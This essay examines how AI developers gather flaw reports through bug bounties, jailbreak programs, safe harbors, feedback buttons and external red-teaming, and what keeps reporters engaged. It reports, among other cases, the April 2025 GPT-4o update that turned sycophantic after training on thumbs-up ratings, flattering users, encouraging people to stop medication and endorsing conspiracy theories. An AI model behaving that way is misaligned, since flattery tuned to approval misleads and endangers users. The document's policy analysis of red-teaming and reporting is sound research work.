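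Eight companies said they excluded AI flaws because reports showed too little demonstrable impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Five cited failures that nobody could reproduce consistently, four considered the risk low enough to accept, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing every jailbreak may not be feasible.

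These are good reasons not to offer everyone a fixed price per jailbreak, which could also bring in more reports than a company can read. They are weaker reasons for refusing reports, because a developer can learn from a failure it cannot fully fix, and a user who gets help with a weapon in her own session can harm people outside it. OpenAI and Anthropic seem to agree that users can cause such harm, since both have paid selected researchers for jailbreaks that concern biological threats.

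Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors, including OpenAI and GitHub, that directed excluded AI issues to an unpaid form, email address or in-app button. According to the decision model, unpaid people keep reporting mainly when they see that their reports matter, so good replies are more important in these channels than in the bounties. However, Anthropic's promise to acknowledge a report within three business days is part of its security program. For jailbreaks and harmful content, the policy gives an email address and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem, but sets no deadline for a reply.

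### How the policies have changed

Piao and colleagues traced 205 AI-related changes to the program terms of 46 vendors between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies changed their AI terms in 2023. At least twenty did in 2024, and thirteen companies that year explicitly added AI flaws to what they accept. More than half of the 205 changes concerned scope.

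Someone whose report a company refused in 2023 might therefore qualify today, but would have to reread the policy to find out. A developer that widens its program's scope could, with little effort, write to the people it turned away under the old rules and tell them that they might now qualify.

Policies that mention AI also promise more to reporters. About 65% of them commit to response times, compared with 31% of other policies, and 67% offer some legal protection, compared with 18%. This is probably because companies with more experience handling reports tend to write fuller policies and are also more likely to have thought about AI.

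Bug bounties differ in how much they pay for AI flaws. Of 33 that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most comparable flaws, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most serious traditional vulnerability.

### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI opened its security bounty in April 2023, with rewards of up to $20,000. Hundreds of people signed up and found 14 flaws within 24 hours, according to Pringle's *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* (2023). In 2025 it raised the top reward to $100,000 (ITPro, *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*).

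In November 2026, OpenAI made its latest increase to bug bounty rewards, raising the maximum for an exceptional critical finding to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The base reward for such a finding is still at most $100,000, and bonuses make up the rest. More researchers will notice the increases in lower rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average, and a less exceptional critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000.

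These amounts are for security vulnerabilities. OpenAI's separate safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, pays much less, with a top reward of $7,500 according to Quinn's article for the technology site Digit. The table compares both bounties with Anthropic's program for unsafe model behaviour.

| Program | What it pays for | Top reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security vulnerabilities | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Public |
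| OpenAI safety | Harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | $7,500 at launch | Public, through an application |
| Anthropic model safety | Jailbreaks that work across many questions about biological threats | $35,000 | Application, invitation and non-disclosure agreement |

OpenAI's safety bounty only partly changes the company's 2023 position. The program accepts some harmful behaviour that is not a security hole, but it excludes jailbreaks. Flaws not on its list may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps", so OpenAI still prefers flaws it can fix one at a time. It handles some other dangers, such as biological risks, in private campaigns that open periodically.

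OpenAI's safety and security teams can also pass reports to each other, so someone who picks the wrong program does not have to start again. Whether this keeps people reporting depends on whether OpenAI tells them about the transfer, because otherwise they may think their report was ignored.

### A bonus for coming back

The November changes included a five-tier loyalty program with larger bonuses at higher tiers. Most bounties reward persistence only indirectly, for example through reputation, but OpenAI's now pays people who report regularly more for the same finding. This may keep some of the best researchers from moving to another company's bounty after a few discoveries.

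Tiered rewards could also spend money on people who would have returned anyway, so a high repeat rate in the top tier would be weak evidence that the rewards work. Comparing people just above and just below a tier's threshold would be better, though those just below may send one more report simply to reach the tier. Offering early promotion to a random selection of people would avoid this problem.

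OpenAI has unintentionally made another useful comparison possible. It pays the difference on any bounty it awarded in the 30 days before the announcement that would have been higher under the new ranges. Someone who received a bounty 29 days before the announcement can therefore get an unexpected payment that someone who received one 31 days before cannot, though both face the same rewards from now on. If the first group returns more often, the likely reasons are the extra money and the goodwill it created. Few people will fall close to the cutoff, so OpenAI might be able to detect only a large effect.

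### Anthropic's two bounties

Anthropic closed its older disclosure program to new reports in May 2026 and directed researchers to a public security bounty. The bounty requires a working proof, and Anthropic may close unverified reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable".

Two of Anthropic's terms could spare reporters some disappointment. Anthropic may still pay $100 for a report that leads only to clearer documentation of a risk. It also warns that it is already reworking how its coding tool, Claude Code, asks permission to run commands, and will probably close as duplicates any reports that this work would resolve. Researchers can then look elsewhere instead of learning weeks later that their work earned nothing.

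Anthropic's promise to acknowledge reports within three business days is modest. HackerOne, which hosts the program, publishes a framework for judging bounties whose baseline example sets time limits for the first decision on whether a report is valid. It allows three business days for critical reports, five for high-severity ones and ten for the rest. The clock starts once the company has enough information to reproduce the problem, so time spent exchanging questions before then would not count. Anthropic promises its best efforts to keep reporters updated but sets no deadline for a decision or a fix.

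Anthropic pays for jailbreaks through a separate program. It offered up to $15,000 in an invitation-only round in August 2024 and up to $25,000 in a later one. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes the current version, which is ongoing and pays up to $35,000 for each new jailbreak that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Accepted researchers can report at any time and get free access to a model for testing. An ongoing program is better for keeping reporters than a series of rounds because they don't have to wait for the next invitation or apply again.

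Participants may say that they belong to the program, but they need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even after the company has resolved it. They also may not reveal the test questions or who else takes part. Anthropic has an obvious reason to restrict disclosure, since a published jailbreak could help someone seeking dangerous biological information. The security bounty asks researchers only to coordinate the timing of disclosure.

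Secrecy has drawbacks for reporters, though. Bounty hunters value learning almost as much as money, and many learn from published reports. A researcher in the secret program also has less to show a future employer. If the finder agrees, Anthropic could reduce this drawback by publishing their name with the date and severity of the finding, which wouldn't release anything dangerous.

### Google's separate channels

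According to Piao and colleagues, Google also has a dedicated program for abuse risks, separate from security flaws. It describes these risks as "often inherent to product features" and rates them by probability as well as impact. Using both measures suits model flaws better than rating only by the worst outcome, because a mildly harmful answer that millions of people see may do more damage than a severe one that almost nobody can trigger.

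Google's form for AI vulnerabilities also asks whether the reporter has published the flaw or plans to soon. Among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed for FLARE-AI, only one other form asked this. The people who receive reports told the researchers that the answer is critical for deciding which reports to handle first.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well any of these companies retain reporters. OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty and Anthropic's terms for its two bounties don't give the share of reporters who submit again or the typical time to fix a reported flaw.

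### Bias bounties

A bias bounty pays people to show that an AI system treats groups of people differently without good reason. Many have been one-off contests. In 2021, for example, Twitter offered prizes of up to $3,500 for demonstrating harm from its photo-cropping algorithm, and accepted entries for about a week.

Testers in a contest can explore a system quickly, but the contest can't keep them reporting after it ends, because they have nowhere to send later findings. A short test is also poorly suited to finding bias, because one unfair answer rarely proves it and testers usually have to compare many answers about different groups. A tester who has built a good set of comparisons could rerun it on each new version of the model, if the company still wanted the results.

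Some companies accept bias reports in permanent programs. Piao and colleagues found that the travel company Skyscanner gives testers an example query to check its AI for bias. An example like this shows testers what the company wants and how much evidence to collect. A permanent program also lets a company measure how many testers return, which is not possible with a single contest.

### One form for several developers

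A researcher who reports the same vulnerability to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google has to complete 17 or 18 fields on three forms. FLARE-AI, the system Longpre and colleagues built after their survey, requires six fields and can send the report to all three companies.

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow, so a person reporting an accidental failure does not have to answer questions about attackers. If the report involves child sexual abuse material, the system stops the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

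A reporter can then give just the required information or fill in up to 30 fields. The system shows policies that the flaw may violate, based on the product she names, and suggests where to send the report. It then creates a file in a standard format that other software can read. She can download the file and send it herself, or choose recipients from a list of dozens of developers, security agencies and public databases.

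Longpre and colleagues designed the form as a compromise between reporters, who wanted it to be simple, and developers, who wanted details such as the model's version and whether the person used the model through a website or another company's product. Most existing forms ask only for the model's name and provide open text boxes. The 49 experts consulted came from 32 organisations and included nine people at AI developers. Some were security researchers who used prototypes to report real flaws they had found. They found ambiguous terms and questions without an "unknown" option, which the team then fixed.

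Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases reporting, which they list as future work. FLARE-AI will probably help with first reports, since people no longer have to search for channels and copy the same text into several forms. Its effect on repeat reporting is less certain. By default, the system does not store reports or require reporters to identify themselves, which protects them but leaves it with no obvious way to tell them what happened to their reports. Reporters who give an address may hear back from all, some or none of the companies they contact.

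Sending reports to everyone also shifts work to the recipients. A careless report that would once have reached one company can now reach dozens, and each has to check it, which could slow replies to other reporters.

Developers could measure both effects in a trial by randomly offering some past reporters the shared form and others the usual one, then counting valid reports, replies and returning reporters in each group. They should also record how many people choose to report anonymously, since few existing systems allow it.

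Longpre and Appel describe a more ambitious 2025 plan, written by 34 authors, that includes a Disclosure Coordination Center. The center would pass flaw reports to every affected company, set waiting periods before publication and help settle requests for more time. Its role would be closer to NASA's in aviation than FLARE-AI's is, and its staff could also press companies that have not answered. The plan would also create channels where anonymous reporters can keep talking to the developer while it reproduces and fixes the flaw, which would solve much of the problem with one-way anonymous forms.

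### What a safe harbor protects

Researchers often have to do things that a company's terms of use forbid in order to find a flaw. Longpre and Appel cite bans on "reverse engineering" and "automatic data collection" as examples. A safe harbor is a developer's promise not to punish people who test its systems in good faith and follow its rules.

The Knight First Amendment Institute sets out a proposal for two safe harbors. A legal safe harbor would protect researchers from some liability, including lawsuits for breaking an AI company's terms of service. A technical safe harbor would stop the company from suspending their accounts for legitimate research. Stanford HAI, a research institute at Stanford University, says the 2025 plan calls for both.

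Researchers fear lawsuits more than bans, but a ban is probably more likely, because a company can impose one in seconds and an automated filter may do so without a human decision. The talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* describes researchers who fear losing access to their accounts, which has happened at several companies. Some also worry that upsetting a developer will hurt their chances of working there.

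The most persistent testers are the most likely to be banned. If each round of testing carries a 2% chance of losing the account, someone who tests twice has a 4% chance of a ban, while someone who tests 20 times has a 33% chance. A banned researcher may be unable to test that developer's models again, however much it pays for reports. Anthropic's jailbreak program addresses this by giving participants a model set aside for authorised attacks. People outside the program, including those who have yet to earn an invitation, have no such arrangement.

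In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. Many now promise narrower protection. Anthropic's security policy, for example, rules out legal action against good-faith research, but the company alone decides what counts as good faith, and the program excludes jailbreaks and harmful content.

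US government policy gives researchers who test AI models only limited protection. In 2022 the Department of Justice said it would no longer seek criminal charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A lawyer for HackerOne told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*) that this does not necessarily cover all AI research. The policy also doesn't prevent a company from closing a researcher's account.

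In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Customers that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to take legal action over it, to make limited exceptions to their terms of service, and to support a researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. Because the wording is standard, researchers don't have to interpret a different promise at each company that adopts it.

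The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Many apps rely on another company's model, so a tester could have permission from the app's maker and still break the rules of the model's developer. She may not know who that developer is. The adopting company's promise to support researchers against outside claims may help her in court, but it will not restore an account that the model's developer has closed.

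It is unclear how widely companies have adopted the framework. HackerOne's announcement lists customers, including Anthropic, but names no adopters. Companies that adopt it can display a banner on their HackerOne profile. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's bounty policy from May 2026, the AI safe harbor field is empty, so there is no sign that Anthropic had adopted it by then. OpenAI runs its security bounty on Bugcrowd, a competing platform.

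### Why a safe harbor is not a pilot's immunity

A safe harbor for AI testing protects people who deliberately try to make someone else's system fail, unlike the waiver for US pilots, which covers their own accidental mistakes. The safe harbor applies because the developer has allowed the test in advance, and only if the tester follows the rules.

The two protections therefore affect different decisions. The waiver gives the pilot a reason to report a mistake she has already made. The tester needs the safe harbor before she starts, because without it she may never look for the flaw. If she finds one, a promise not to sue removes a risk of reporting it, but she still needs a reason to write the report, such as payment, recognition or the prospect of a fix.

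Testers sometimes make mistakes, such as accidentally seeing another customer's data while checking a vulnerability. Anthropic's rules allow for inadvertent access but require the tester to include it in her report and not to keep the data. This is the part of a safe harbor that most resembles aviation immunity. The promise should be clear, because a tester who expects punishment for the accident may hide both the accident and the flaw.

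Pilots' reports are also handled more independently, because NASA receives them but the FAA decides on penalties. An AI developer usually writes the safe harbor, receives the report and judges whether the tester followed the rules, even when the report embarrasses it. Anthropic applies the policy that was in force when a researcher disclosed a vulnerability, but it still judges good faith itself. If an outside body heard disputes over good faith, the promise of safe harbor would be more believable to researchers who have never dealt with the company.

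## Feedback buttons in AI products

Most people who see a chatbot fail will never fill in a bounty form, but they can usually click a thumbs-down button. Developers collect a lot of information through these buttons and promise users very little in return.

### What a click sends

To report a dangerous answer in a ChatGPT conversation, a user taps thumbs down, then "Select an issue", then "Safety or Legal concern", according to OpenAI's help site. The companies behind the main assistants keep different data after a user clicks a feedback button, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and a Microsoft help page.

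| Assistant | What the developer gets | How long it keeps this | Who may read it | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The whole conversation | No period given | OpenAI staff | Yes, even if the user has opted out |
| Gemini | The conversation, or the last 24 hours of chats if the user has turned off saved activity | Up to 3 years, disconnected from the account | Trained reviewers | Yes |
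| Claude | The whole conversation | Up to 5 years | Anthropic, after removing the user's ID | Yes |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The thumb, then the prompt and answer once the user presses Submit | No period given | Microsoft, and at work the IT administrator, who sees the user's name | "Only to improve Copilot" |

The main drawback of clicking a feedback button is the loss of privacy. Someone who opted out of training because she discusses her health with ChatGPT has to let OpenAI train on the whole conversation to report one dangerous answer. Similarly, Anthropic does not train on business customers' Claude chats by default, but clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button permits it. The owner of a business account can switch the buttons off.

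Microsoft collects the least at first, taking only the thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating until the user presses Submit. It asks permission before collecting extra files or logs. But an employee may still not report a bad answer if she doesn't want the IT department to see her question.

None of the four companies promises on these pages to tell a user what came of a thumbs-down. Microsoft has a portal where people can look up the feedback they sent. OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports sent through a separate web form, *Report Content*. If it acts on a report, it notifies the owner of the offending content, but it doesn't promise to notify the person who reported it.

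If a developer never replies, users should stop writing comments long before they stop clicking feedback buttons, so the developer may keep getting ratings without explanations. The reporter in the earlier model values action at 10 and counts each unanswered report as a failure to act. If the effort of a click is 0.1 on the same scale, she keeps clicking until she thinks the chance of action is only 1%, which takes 196 unanswered clicks. If the effort of writing an explanation is 2, she stops after six unanswered explanations.

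### How often people click

Clicking a feedback button seems to take almost no effort, yet few people do it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a random sample of 372 developers who used an AI assistant inside Google's own programming software. Each had made more than ten requests between March and May 2025. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work.

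At least 172 of the 372 developers never clicked in nine weeks, since there were only 200 clicks in total. The clicks were also clustered, with an average of 1.7 in each conversation that had any, whereas clicks spread at random would nearly all have landed in different conversations. A few irritated or delighted people probably made a good part of the clicks.

Programmers using their employer's tool may click more or less often than the general public, so 0.6% is only a rough guide to consumer products. There seem to be no published figures on how many users click again within a given period, how clickers differ from other users, or whether people click less as they get used to a product. Developers that store clicks with an account could calculate these figures before they remove the user's ID.

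AI companies should separately count people who stop using the product. In the Google study, developers whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15). When unhappy users leave, they stop giving thumbs-downs, so the average rating improves.

Nam and colleagues also had a language model judge the mood of each follow-up message. This gave a positive or negative signal for about 8% of turns, more than 13 times as many as the buttons did. Most of the signals were negative. When two of the researchers labelled 150 messages by hand, the automated labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The method doesn't require people to volunteer reports, so it could provide some of the feedback missing from those who never click the buttons.

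Detecting annoyance in users' messages can't entirely replace feedback buttons. A user who believes a false answer won't sound annoyed, and one who recognizes the error may just close the window. Developers also can't rely on models to check their own answers. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares a model's revisions with and without the user's feedback and concludes that the feedback contains information that language models miss.

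### How clicks can misstate the failure rate

Suppose a developer replaces one model with another that is more agreeable but wrong twice as often. Suppose also that users click thumbs down on some wrong answers and on some correct answers they dislike.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Thumbs down on failures | 600 (3%) | 200 (0.5%) |
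| Thumbs down on sound answers | 2,940 (0.3%) | 1,920 (0.2%) |
| All thumbs down | 3,540 | 2,120 |

Thumbs-downs fall by 40% while failures double. The thumbs-down rate is also far below the failure rate, at 0.35% for a model that fails 2% of the time. Collecting more clicks wouldn't fix these errors, because they come from who clicks and when.

A developer could avoid this by having people check 2,000 answers chosen at random, whether or not anyone clicked on them. They would find about 40 failures from the old model and 80 from the new one, a difference too large to be due to chance. But a random check of that size would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Clicks are more useful for finding such rare failures than for measuring how common failures are.

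### Disliking an answer and reporting a failure

In the example, only 17% of the thumbs-downs on the old model pointed to a failure. Real users also click because an answer is too long or because the model refused a request that the rules forbid. Nam and colleagues note that people may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with one that is subtly wrong. Praise is also an unreliable sign that a model followed its rules. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes an example of a user who responded positively after a jailbreak worked.

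ChatGPT uses the same thumb button for both kinds of feedback and separates them only if the user then chooses a reason. Gemini also makes choosing a reason optional. Google encourages users to pick "Offensive / Unsafe" where it applies, since a "Bad response" rating alone doesn't identify the problem. In Workspace, its suite of office programs, Google offers "Bad suggestion" for general feedback and a separate "Report" option for spam, fraud or illegal content.

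Separate "dislike" and "report" buttons would help developers keep people reporting as well as sort the reports. Someone who dislikes the tone of an answer probably doesn't expect a reply, but someone who reports instructions for self-harm may well feel ignored without one. A developer can't reply to every dislike, but it might manage to reply to the much smaller number of people who report something dangerous. Users would have to understand the difference, though, and some will choose "report" for any answer that annoys them.

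### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how approval ratings contributed to this behavior.

During training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not separate the effect of the click-based signal from that of the other changes.

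Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, and the automated tests generally looked good, though none tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call".

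The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It had been watching user feedback over the weekend, and people were also complaining in public. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, describe posts in which the model encouraged people to stop taking medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. They think OpenAI acted partly because so many users were describing the same problem on Twitter.

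User feedback therefore helped both to cause the failure and to reveal it. A thumbs-up for an answer that endorses a user's delusion looks the same in the data as one for a correct proof, whereas in a written complaint the user explains what went wrong. But OpenAI was lucky that this failure was funny and easy to share. Dai and colleagues contrast it with Reddit threads from around the same time, which described people in severe mental health crises after long conversations with ChatGPT but drew no comparable public response. They acknowledge that this second problem was probably harder to fix than the first, which OpenAI could undo by restoring an old version.

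### When a reported pothole gets fixed

There are no public data on whether people click feedback buttons again after a developer acts on their feedback. The nearest evidence on ordinary users comes from people reporting street problems in cities. Sjoberg and colleagues analysed 399,364 reports that 154,957 people sent through FixMyStreet between 2007 and 2013. At least half of these people had sent only one report.

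Of people whose first problem was marked as fixed, 24.1% reported again, compared with 13.6% of the rest. This gap probably overstates the effect of fixes, because reporters had marked most of them themselves, and someone who returns to the site to do that is already more involved than average. The researchers therefore left out those fixes. They looked at whether the council or another user had marked the first problem as fixed within 35 days, and whether the reporter sent anything more between then and the end of a year.

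After adjusting for the date, the council and whether the first report had a photo, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of people who got a fix reported again, compared with 11.6% of those who did not, a difference of 6.6 percentage points, or 57%. The difference stayed at about six points when they moved the cut-off to anywhere between 15 and 60 days, and it was about the same whether or not people had attached a photo.

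FixMyStreet e-mails the reporter when somebody else marks a problem as fixed. The people in the first group therefore got both the fix and a notification about it, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. *Grounds for Optimism about Grounds for Optimism*, a commentary on the study, adds that a problem marked as fixed may not have been fixed because of the report. This matters less for retention, since reporters who wrongly believe their report led to the fix may be just as encouraged.

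The effect on the number of reports is small. If everyone had an 11.6% chance of reporting again after each report, 100 newcomers would send 113 reports in total. At 18.2%, they would send 122, or 8% more. In the study, a fix also predicted the number of later reports less strongly than attaching a photo did, which suggests that persistence depends more on the person than on the first experience. Most people whose pothole was fixed did not report again within the year, perhaps because they didn't come across another one.

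### Showing residents the work

Boston sent some users of its reporting app photographs of city workers dealing with their requests. Buell, Porter and Norton (2021), in *Surfacing the Submerged State*, found that these users sent 60% more requests, in 38% more categories, over the next 13 months than users who got no photographs. The increase lasted for 11 months. It was largest among people whose earlier requests the city had handled at least moderately well, so photographs seem to work better as an addition to good service than as a substitute for it.

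Frequent reporters have more chances to receive a photograph, so the 60% figure may be too high if the analysis did not fully account for this. Still, an 11-month effect is much longer than most of the hospital reminder programs achieved.

The researchers also showed Boston residents a website that displayed requests and the city's work on them. Residents who used it became 14% more trusting of the city government and 12% more supportive. Those who also saw the growing backlog of unfinished requests trusted the government about as much as people who saw nothing. A developer that publishes its unfixed flaws might therefore earn less goodwill than if it published only its successes, but no less than if it published nothing.

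Visible repairs can also lead more people to report problems. In a field experiment in Buenos Aires, summarised by the Weiss Fund, the city repaired more of the broken sidewalks that residents had reported. Other residents then became more likely to request maintenance, and most of the new requests came from people who had never filed one before.

### Why a changed model is harder to show

When a developer changes a model, no individual user can see the effect, which is a shift in how often a kind of answer appears across millions of conversations. A pothole repair is easier to see because it happens in one place. Neighbours notice it without having to read anything, a photograph can prove it, and one council was clearly responsible for it.

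Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a drug in 10% of answers, and an update reduces this to 1%. A reporter who asks the question five more times has a 59% chance of seeing no errors without the update and a 95% chance with it, so five good answers are weak evidence that anything has changed. If she gets a wrong answer after the update, she may conclude that the developer ignored her.

The developer may not know whose report changed the model's behavior either, especially if it trained the model on thousands of clicks at once. The GPT-4o rollback was unusual because a single version had caused the problem and OpenAI could withdraw it.

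The closest equivalent to Boston's photograph would be a count of wrong answers before and after the change. A developer could tell the reporter that, on 500 questions like hers, the old model gave a wrong dose 50 times and the new one five times. This would also prepare her for occasional wrong answers from the new model.

### Adding up individual reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues propose a framework called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time to find patterns, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body. A developer can act fastest but may ignore or hide the results. An outside body can apply public pressure but may run out of money. The researchers know of no public system of this kind in mainstream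 use for AI.

Two US systems show why the framework requires both patterns and action. The federal consumer finance agency passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to answer the person who complained, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no further enforcement or legislation that came from the complaints taken together. Staff at the national system for vaccine side effects instead look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered several this way. Feedback buttons resemble the vaccine system, because developers look for patterns in the clicks but don't answer the people who clicked.

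Counting reports can also show whether a failure hits some groups harder. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, compare a group's share of reports with its share of users. Suppose that Swahili speakers are 4% of a chatbot's users but send 7% of the reports, which is β = 1.75 times their share. Let b be the most by which their number of reports per failure could exceed the average. Their failure rate is then at least

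β / b

times the average. If b is 1.25, they suffer at least 1.4 times as many failures per user as average. If they might be twice as ready to report, the minimum falls to 0.875, so the reports would not show that they are worse off at all.

The method is designed to check reports as they arrive, without waiting for a full year of data. On records of vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, it found groups already known to suffer more harm, with a fraction of the data originally used to identify them. An AI developer can't estimate b from reports alone, but could do so by checking a random sample of conversations from each group and comparing the failures it finds with the reports it received.

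### Replying to very large numbers of people

Replying personally to everyone who clicks thumbs down is impractical for a large product. If a product gets a million of these clicks a month and each takes two minutes to read and answer, the developer needs about 200 full-time staff. Dai, Raji and colleagues list two ways to stay in touch that take less work: public notices of problems and changes, and messages to the people who reported a particular problem.

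An automatic receipt takes even less effort, but a standard thank-you note may do little to keep users reporting if a reply's content matters, as the trial with Swedish doctors suggests. A receipt would be more useful if users could learn from it that the developer already knows about the flaw, or that the flaw is new and a person will look at it.

Developers could use grouped notices to tell people what happened to their reports. Software would sort similar reports together, a person would check each large group, and everyone who sent a report in that group would get a message when the developer fixed the flaw or decided not to. Anthropic already groups conversations by topic with a system called Clio, but it does this to study how people use Claude. Suppose 50 recurring flaws account for 300,000 of the million clicks. If staff spend 40 hours on each flaw, 13 people can do the work in a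 month. The people who made the other 700,000 clicks would get only a receipt.

The main risk is putting a report in the wrong group. The user who sent it will then hear that the developer has fixed a flaw she can still see, which may be worse than hearing nothing. Each notice should therefore describe the failure in a sentence and let the user say that hers was different.

Users could do some of the grouping themselves. *Devil's in the details*, by Thian, describes a comparison of two US cities. Letting residents comment on, like or follow each other's requests was associated with twice the probability of a request being closed, and with closure five days sooner. This is weak evidence because the two cities may differ in many other ways. Chatbot users also can't browse each other's private conversations, but they could click "this happened to me too" on a public list of known flaws.

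A developer can publish a list of changes without having users' contact details, and the list also reaches people who have never reported anything. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. Users still have to find the list and recognise their own reports in it, as nurses did with hospital newsletters. They would recognise a report more easily in an entry such as "reduced wrong doses for children's medicines, after 212 reports" than in "improved accuracy". The developer would have to leave out details that could help someone exploit a flaw it had not fully fixed.

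### The privacy cost of being able to reply

Google and Anthropic have a good reason to cut the link between feedback and the person who sent it because the attached conversations may be about an illness, a divorce or a crime. People who report the most serious failures often have the most to lose if the link leaks or a court orders the company to reveal it.

The developer does not have to store users' names with their conversations. The app could keep the report's case number on the user's device and show the decision once the developer posts it, so the user would not have to remember to check. This would fail if the user changed phones or deleted the app. The developer would also have to make sure its ordinary logs did not reveal who looked up which number.

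A developer that does keep an address could delete it after sending the decision, or after 90 days if there is no decision. It could still measure the repeat rate by storing only the dates of each account's reports, separately from their content. Those dates reveal something about a person, but far less than a conversation kept for three or five years.

The developer could also add an optional "tell me what happens" checkbox to the report form and explain what data will be stored if the user ticks it. People who tick it are probably keener than the rest, so a developer that tracked only them would overestimate how many other users report again.

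## External red-teaming programs and public challenges

A company cannot answer every user who clicks thumbs down, but it could easily write to the far fewer outsiders who test its models by arrangement. Organisers of external red-teaming usually know who their testers are, so they could also count how many return. Few organisers seem to report publicly that they do either.

### Four ways to bring in outside testers

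Outsiders can test a model as contracted experts, members of a standing network, government staff or entrants in an open contest, and the terms differ a good deal between these roles.

| | Contracted experts | Standing network | Government testers | Open contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The developer picks people for one campaign | People apply once, then wait for a call | A public institute hires them | Anyone can sign up |
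| Access | Often an unreleased version | Unreleased or released versions | Agreed with the developer | Models with hidden names, on the organiser's website |
| Pay | For the project | For time spent on a project | Salary | Prizes for findings |
| Secrecy | Usually a non-disclosure agreement | A non-disclosure agreement, sometimes with no end date | Agreed with the developer | The organiser publishes totals and withholds most successful attacks |
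| News of results | Public summaries | Public summaries | Full data from some contests | A quick verdict on each entry, then a research paper |

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs an external red-teaming campaign. Staff first decide which risks matter most and look for testers who know about them. The priorities included natural science and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. Staff then choose which version of the model to share, write instructions, and ask testers to record each finding with the conversation, a category and a risk rating. Afterwards, staff compare the findings with OpenAI's policies. If no policy covers a finding, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave.

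The version of a model that testers receive affects how useful their findings are. Testing an early version without safety measures shows what the model can do, but OpenAI may have dealt with a flaw in it long before release. Testing the finished product gives more realistic results, though by then the public is using it too.

OpenAI turns some findings into automated tests that it can repeat on later models. For DALL-E 3, it used GPT-4 to write a larger set of prompts based on the testers' own. Testers of GPT-4o found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI built safeguards and a test for this. A finding can therefore be useful for years even if the tester never returns. OpenAI publishes selected examples in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but Ahmad and colleagues describe no step for telling individual testers what happened to their findings.

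In 2023 OpenAI also recruited a standing network of red-teamers, so that it would not have to search for testers before every release. It pays members for their time on projects, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year. Between projects, members can discuss general red-teaming practice with each other. But they may not be asked to test every model, and OpenAI said it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns.

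The repeat rate is therefore a poor measure of whether members want to come back. Suppose a network has 100 members, and the developer invites 20 of them to a second campaign. If 15 accept, the repeat rate is 15%, but 75% of those invited returned. A developer should publish both figures, along with how many members asked to leave.

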